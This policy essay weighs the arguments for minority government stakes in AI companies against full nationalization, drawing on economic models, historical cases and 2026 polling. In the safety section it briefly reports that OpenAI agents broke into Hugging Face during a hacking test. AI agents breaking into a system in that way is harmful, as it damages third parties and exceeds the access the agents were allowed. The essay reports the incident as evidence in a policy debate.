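The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced and had moved no further by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It too will lapse on January 3 unless Congress passes it. Nine months after introducing the bill, Hawley spoke against government ownership of industry, so he evidently did not regard the clause as an endorsement of public ownership.

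## The arguments for and against government ownership

The main argument for a minority stake is financial. A non-voting stake in OpenAI might pay for a public dividend, but it would not let officials stop a dangerous model. The main argument for a full takeover is safety, since officials could then stop such a model, though there might then be little profit to share. Some objections apply to any government shareholding, and others apply only if the government runs the company.

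### A return on public knowledge

Senator Bernie Sanders argues that the public should own part of the AI companies because it supplied their raw material. In a statement from his office, he says AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and the work of tens of millions of writers, artists and others. American military and science agencies also paid for much of the early research, funding AI for decades before anyone made a profit from it. This argument could justify a stake or a takeover, but it supports a stake better, because a company can repay the public without giving up control.

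The argument does not establish how much the companies owe, or to whom. The books, photographs and computer code came from all over the world, but Sanders's fund would pay only Americans. Drug companies also build on public research, and few people think the government should own half of them. TNW's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* lists property rights and discouraged investment among the objections to his plan. Investors who expect the government to take half of a successful company will put less money into the next one, which is a serious problem if the transfer is compulsory but not if it is a gift.

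Critics also propose taxing the companies instead. Michael Bloomberg, the founder of the financial news company, wrote in July that Washington should fix the tax code if AI companies contribute too little (Roytburg, 2026, *Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan would make ‘George Orwell blush’*). The R Street Institute also prefers broad-based taxes. The federal corporate tax rate is 21 percent, so the government already has a larger claim on OpenAI's future profits than the 5 percent stake would give it. On a taxable profit of $100 billion, the tax would bring in $21 billion. The stake would entitle the government to about $4 billion of the remaining $79 billion if the company paid all of it out.

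Shares have one advantage over a profit tax, which raises nothing until a company makes a profit. Shares can be worth a great deal while the company is still losing money, and a fund can sell them.

Bloomberg adds that people who want to share in the gains can buy stock once the companies go public. Anthropic and SpaceX have since gone public. But roughly four in ten American adults, mostly those with the least money to invest, own no stock, and a public fund would give them a share of the gains too.

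### Buying goodwill

Trump argues that Americans will like AI better if they profit from it. Kalash makes the same case to the companies, suggesting that giving up a small equity stake may cost them less than punitive regulation, antitrust action or a forced breakup later. This argument supports only a minority stake, since a company the government had taken over would have no independence left to protect.

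The sums are probably too small to change many minds about AI. At its November valuation, 5 percent of OpenAI would provide a one-time payment of about $184 a person. Many people also have reasons to dislike AI that a dividend would not remove. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimates that about 15 million American workers could lose their jobs over a ten-year transition, according to Financial Express' *Tech layoffs are surging*, though he expects the losses to be temporary.

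People may also distrust AI companies that offer the public a stake. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked Americans about regulations that AI companies had proposed. It found that 9 percent thought the companies mainly wanted to protect the public, while 43 percent thought they mainly wanted to benefit themselves. Kalash, who favors small stakes, worries that companies would use them to gain "political indulgence". If that happened, the public would get weaker rules in exchange for its dividend.

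### A regulator that owns shares

Security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders do not oppose public stakes outright, but *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Schneier on Security, 2026) warns that owning AI companies would give the government a reason to remove regulations, suppress competition and promote AI where it does not belong. They write that a fund that gained from Nvidia's next $5 trillion of growth would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor.

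The objection applies to both stakes and takeovers, but it is much stronger when the government owns more. Suppose a new safety rule cut the value of the leading AI companies by a tenth. A government that owned 5 percent of OpenAI would lose about $6 billion on paper, which is less than a thousandth of what it spends in a year and too little to sway most officials. A government that owned half of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX would lose about $240 billion, and members of Congress would certainly hear complaints about it.

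Japan has had a conflict of this kind for decades. By law, its finance minister must own more than a third of the cigarette maker Japan Tobacco, and the country was slow to restrict smoking indoors. When parliament restricted it in 2018, it exempted many small bars and restaurants. Restaurant owners and tobacco farmers had also lobbied against the rules, so the shareholding was at most one of several causes.

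The Competitive Enterprise Institute goes further and argues that a government that shares in companies' profits "inevitably" comes to direct them. Trump's deals don't support such a strong claim. His administration overruled U.S. Steel, where it has a veto but no meaningful share of the profits. At Intel, where it has a large financial interest, it must normally vote as the board recommends.

### Who pays if the boom ends

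A government that owns part of an AI company may feel obliged to rescue it. Kalash fears that taxpayers would become "the buyer of last resort", covering losses after private investors had taken the gains. Techdirt asks how the government would keep the public from "holding the bag" if the AI market fell. A full takeover carries this risk too, though the losses would then already belong to the government.

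Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* points out that the public would pay nothing for its shares under Sanders's plan, so it would lose nothing if their price fell. That would be true at first, but once millions of households expected an annual payment, a collapse in the share price would cut their income, and they would press Congress to do something.

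Kalash would write "no automatic rescue" into the terms of any stake, but such promises are hard to keep. For years the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told investors that the government did not guarantee their debts. In September 2008 the government took control of both anyway and promised them up to $200 billion. But it had owned no shares in them beforehand, and none in AIG or General Motors before it rescued those companies. It rescued all four because it feared what would happen if they failed, and it might rescue a large AI company for the same reason, whether or not it owned a stake.

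Schneier and Sanders proposed in August that if investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic, the government should turn the companies into publicly run national laboratories (*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*).

### Foreign customers

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, argues that customers abroad would distrust AI that the US government partly owned. A foreign ministry or bank that sends confidential documents to an American model might wonder who else could read them. A takeover would worry such customers most, but even a small stake could matter. After the 2025 deal that made the government a large shareholder in Intel, the company warned investors that the government's stake could hurt its business abroad and expose it to foreign rules on subsidies.

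Foreign customers already have good reason to worry that Washington will cut off their access, however. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, although it owned no shares in the company. A customer in Canada or Germany would hardly be safer with a wholly private supplier.

Wholly private AI suppliers may also become rarer. According to Kalash, India's government may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a leading Indian developer, in return for public support, and the Gulf states are building their AI industries with sovereign wealth. If many governments own part of their national AI company, an American stake will stand out less.

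### Picking winners and losing the race

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in March that nationalizing AI would hand America's lead to its competitors. According to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), he accepts that a government built the atomic bomb but points out that private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state is far more powerful. Top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, more than any civil service pays, and governments have a poor record with ambitious software. The FBI, for example, spent about $170 million on a case management system it abandoned in 2005.

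This is a strong argument against a takeover in which officials set salaries and approve purchases. It is weaker against one that leaves the managers alone, as the Obama administration mostly did at General Motors, and it hardly applies to a 5 percent stake.

R Street extends its argument to government stakes in AI companies. It says officials who co-owned the companies would have to decide which firms deserved support and which technical approaches to develop, and the companies would then compete to please politicians. It cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a regulator responsible for an industry comes to identify the public interest with the existing companies. President Jimmy Carter later put Kahn in charge of the agency that set airline routes and fares, and Kahn concluded that the airlines' influence over it was so entrenched that the government should abolish it.

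The airline agency owned no airlines, so Kahn's experience is evidence more about regulation than ownership. Still, it reveals a weakness in Sam Altman's reported plan for the government to hold 5 percent of every leading developer. The government would have a reason to protect all the established companies from a newcomer in which it owned nothing, even though equal stakes would remove its reason to favor OpenAI over Anthropic.

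### A tool for the president

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned on June 5 that what he called a central government AI could rewrite history, monitor Americans and make access to services depend on approved behavior, according to *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026). Bloomberg made a similar point about propaganda. Greg Lukianoff, who runs a free speech organization, warned that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself", according to R Street.

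R Street's best example of such abuse involves companies that the government does not own. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened to revoke broadcasters' licenses because he was angry about their coverage of the war with Iran. The episode makes it easier to believe that officials would abuse power over AI, but it also suggests that they wouldn't need shares to do it and that a non-voting stake would add little to the pressure they can already apply.

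A takeover would add a great deal to the government's power over AI companies. Private owners can refuse an order and go to court, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon demanded different terms, and the public then learns about the dispute. After a takeover, managers who owed their jobs to the president could retrain a model to favor him without anyone outside the company noticing.

The Constitution might offer some protection. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, a passenger railroad whose board the government controls, must respect the First Amendment. A nationalized AI lab would probably have to as well, whereas a private lab can have its model refuse to discuss any topic. But the government is allowed to choose its own messages, and its lawyers could argue that a state-owned model's answers are government speech, which no court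 has ruled on.

### Would a passive fund answer the objections?

Kalash proposes putting non-voting shares in a fund separate from the agencies that regulate or buy AI. Removing the votes would answer part of the political objection, because officials could not elect directors or vote on a company's plans. It might also reassure a few foreign customers. But it would not reduce the regulator's conflict of interest, because non-voting shares lose as much value as voting shares when profits fall.

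An independent fund would help somewhat more, because the official who tests a new model would not manage the shares or earn a bonus when they rose. But Congress would still write the laws, and its members would answer to the voters who received the dividends.

Norway's oil fund, widely regarded as a model of good management, has run into this problem. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the fund's ethical rules for selling shares while it reviewed them. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the largest American technology companies, which make up a large part of the market.

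Kalash would add firm rules against special treatment in antitrust cases, liability law and government contracts. These rules would be useful because judges and journalists could check whether officials follow them. A later Congress could still repeal them, and it could also give the shares voting rights.

The most effective remedy may be to sell most of the AI shares and buy a broad mix of investments. Sovereign wealth funds usually invest a state's surplus revenue, according to Schena (2026), so their managers can choose what to buy. A fund that began with donated AI shares would hold little else, and it would lose much of its value if the industry declined. After diversifying, it would have much less reason to protect AI companies, but the public would also own much less of them.

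The difficulty is therefore the fund's purpose. The Windfall Trust, a research group that Financial Express quotes, describes a tension between earning the highest return for citizens and keeping influence over the most advanced systems. Sanders wants the influence, and Gizmodo quotes him as saying that the government would use its votes and board seats "to block decisions that hurt our citizens". A passive fund cannot do that, so Sanders could not adopt Kalash's safeguards without giving up the influence that is half of his plan.

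### The safety case for a state project

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Incidents like this have made the public more worried about AI, according to Jacobin's *Public Ownership of Key Economic Sectors Is Popular* (2026). If later models can do much more damage, it is reasonable to doubt that companies should decide for themselves what risks to take. This is an argument for government control, which a non-voting stake would not provide.

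Companies may also take more risks than any of them would like, because each fears coming second. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team in their model has a level of skill, *c*, and chooses a level of care, *s*, between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability *s*.

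Suppose one team has a skill of 0.9, and its only rival has a skill of 0.6 and takes no care. The better team can win only if it keeps its own care below 0.3, which means a chance of disaster above 70 percent. With no rival, it could take full care and still win.

In the model, the danger can increase with the number of teams and with their enmity, meaning how much each team would mind another team's success. A government that merged the American labs would leave only one American team, which should reduce the danger. But China's developers would still be racing, and enmity would rise if Beijing saw the merged lab as a weapons program. The model doesn't show which effect would be larger in practice.

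Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay forecast a government AGI project, gave the best-known argument that such a project would be safer. He thought private labs could not protect their model weights from Chinese spies, and that a technology with decisive military power needed a proper chain of command, which a startup does not have. A secure project with a comfortable lead over China could use some of that lead to make its models safe.

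Such a project would have little lead to give up, since the best Chinese models are only a few months behind the best American ones. Government projects can also fail to keep secrets. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed details of the Manhattan Project's bomb to Moscow, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949.

The United States started the Manhattan Project because it feared a German bomb. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had learned that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work continued. An AI project started because of a race with China might also continue after that reason had disappeared.

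### A race between states

The usual argument for a state project is that superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that this is also the best reason not to start one, because a country that expected to lose the race might attack before it was over. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which both countries would be better off if neither raced, but each will race if it thinks the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. An agreement that both sides can verify could therefore solve a trust dilemma, but an openly national project would make such an agreement harder to reach.

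In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect a rival to sabotage any project that seems close to giving one country dominance, for example with a cyberattack on its data centers. A single government project would be an obvious target.

One possible reply is that China's leaders may already see OpenAI and Google as part of the American war effort. Both companies sell their models to the Pentagon, and the government has decided who could use OpenAI's newest model and when. If China's leaders see little difference between these companies and a state laboratory, nationalization would not alarm them much more. This is a guess about what a few officials believe, and there is little public evidence either way.

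The danger of concentrated power is easier to assess, because it does not depend on how China reacts. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson leaned against merging the projects, mainly because it would concentrate power. They were unsure how a merger would affect the race with China or the risk of theft. With several labs, no single group controls all the best models, and each lab can expose what another is doing. These checks matter more as AI improves. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some refuse. A government that could use AI instead would face less resistance.

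The government has not been consistently more careful than the companies. In 2026 officials were cautious about foreigners and hackers getting powerful models, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A state-owned lab would probably worry more than a private one about some dangers and less about others, especially those its own government might cause.

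Government ownership could slow the race between AI companies without merging them. An investor who owns part of every competitor gains little when one beats another. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu (2018) found that ticket prices on US air routes were 3 to 7 percent higher because the same investors owned shares in competing airlines, though other economists dispute the result. By the same logic, a government that owned half of every AI lab would have less interest in rushed releases. The commission in Sanders's bill could not make full use of this, because it would not be allowed to coordinate the behavior of rival companies.

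In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational version of government ownership, in which several countries would run one secure laboratory and ban the most advanced AI work everywhere else. The plan would avoid a race between states only if China took part.

Regulation could deliver much of the safety benefit of government ownership with less concentration of power. A law that let officials block a dangerous release would work regardless of who owned the company, and it would leave several labs to watch one another. A takeover would also give the government control over what a lab builds in secret before release. That would be valuable if training itself became dangerous, but officials could get some of that control by requiring inspections.

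### Who took which side

Altman met Sanders privately in early June, soon after the senator announced his plan. Altman said that he too wanted the public to have equity in AI companies but could not support 50 percent, according to Fortune (2026). Sanders later called the conversation a "good discussion" and Altman a "good politician", Fortune reports, but he still thought that the companies' interests and the public's were not aligned. Democratic Senator Ed Markey lists "sharing the AI wealth" among the six priorities of his AI agenda, according to TNW, but that priority does not commit him to government ownership.

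Republicans are divided. Trump likes the idea of a public stake, but Senators Ted Cruz and Josh Hawley have both spoken against government ownership, even though Hawley is one of the party's harshest critics of the industry. Sacks said he could "almost support" Sanders's plan as a "stupidity tax" on AI executives who had frightened people with talk of mass job losses. He then came out against the plan, but acknowledged that it also appealed to conservatives.

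Investors in AI companies have been quieter about government ownership than their usual politics would suggest. Techdirt notes that many venture capitalists furiously opposed the Biden administration's mostly voluntary AI policies, then said nothing when Trump talked about taking shares. It singles out Marc Andreessen, who had said on a podcast that socialism "never works" and later joined a government policy board. The investors may have decided it was safer not to argue with Trump, or concluded that nothing would come of his idea.

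### What the public thinks

Polls have found strong support for public ownership or strong opposition to it, depending on the question. In the most widely reported poll, Verasight told half of its respondents that Sanders had proposed the plan and the other half only that "a Senator" had. CNBC asked voters about government shareholdings in general. Opinion Today (2026) quotes the CNBC results, and Wilkins gives the details in Spanish in *Los votantes desconfían de la propiedad del gobierno en empresas*. Napolitan News Service (2025) conducted an earlier survey after the Intel deal.

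| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | For | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, sponsor unnamed | 849 adults, June 18–19, 2026 | Making AI companies transfer 50 percent of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public" | 69% | 32% | No such option |
| Verasight, Sanders named | 841 adults, same dates | The same | 64% | 36% | No such option |
| CNBC | 1,000 registered voters, July 8–12, 2026 | Whether the federal government should own part of US-based companies | 19% | 49% | 32% |
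| Napolitan, general question | 1,000 registered voters, August 25–26, 2025 | Whether the government should take a significant stake in a private company | 23% | 56% | About 21% |
| Napolitan, Intel | The same voters | The government's stake in Intel | 43% | 38% | About 19% |

CNBC's undecided voters explain only part of the gap between Verasight's 69 percent and CNBC's 19 percent. Among CNBC's respondents with an opinion, 28 percent thought that government shareholding was appropriate. Verasight asked about a fund that the American public would own, without mentioning the government, votes, board seats or any cost to investors. Its respondents had also just answered a long series of questions about AI taking jobs, helping to build weapons and escaping human control, which may have made them more inclined to favor action on the companies. CNBC did not ask about AI, so some voters may dislike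 government shareholding in general but make an exception for this industry.

Napolitan's survey is a better test of wording, because the same people answered both questions. Support was 20 points higher for the Intel stake than for government stakes in general. Even so, voters wanted, by 43 percent to 32, the government to sell its Intel shares as soon as possible. The Washington Times (2025) reported on another poll from that month, which found bipartisan support for the Intel deal and described it as part of an effort to compete with China.

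Naming Sanders seems to reduce support mainly among Republicans. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 82 percent of Democrats, 77 percent of independents and 59 percent of Republicans supported the plan when the question didn't mention him. When it did, Republican support fell to 48 percent. The five-point difference among all respondents could be chance, since each half of the sample has a margin of error of about four points.

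No known national poll in 2026 asked Americans of all parties whether the government should "nationalize" AI companies. The closest question went only to Democratic voters, in a September survey that Chance Phillips commissioned for an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin. Far more of them supported than opposed "public ownership and operation" of AI, though support was higher for health care and the electrical grid. Public operation goes well beyond holding shares, so full nationalization has real support in at least one party.

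Calling government ownership "socialism" would probably reduce support for it among some Americans. In an August CBS News poll, more Americans viewed socialism unfavorably than favorably. When people explained the term in their own words, they most often mentioned government control or ownership.

More people support regulation than government ownership. In Verasight's survey, 81 percent would let the federal government block the release of an AI system it found risky. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a group that favors stricter rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 65 percent wanted mandatory government reviews of advanced models before release, while 22 percent preferred voluntary reviews. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers.

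Americans want these controls even though many doubt the government's competence. In a May poll by CBS News, about two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure that AI is used appropriately. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in February that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Democrats also support Sanders's fund the most, which presidential appointees would run.

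Voters seem to have lost trust in technology companies faster than they have gained it in the government. According to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, 52 percent of voters in June considered Big Tech the greater threat to the country's future, and 47 percent chose big government. In 2019, 58 percent chose big government and 35 percent chose Big Tech.
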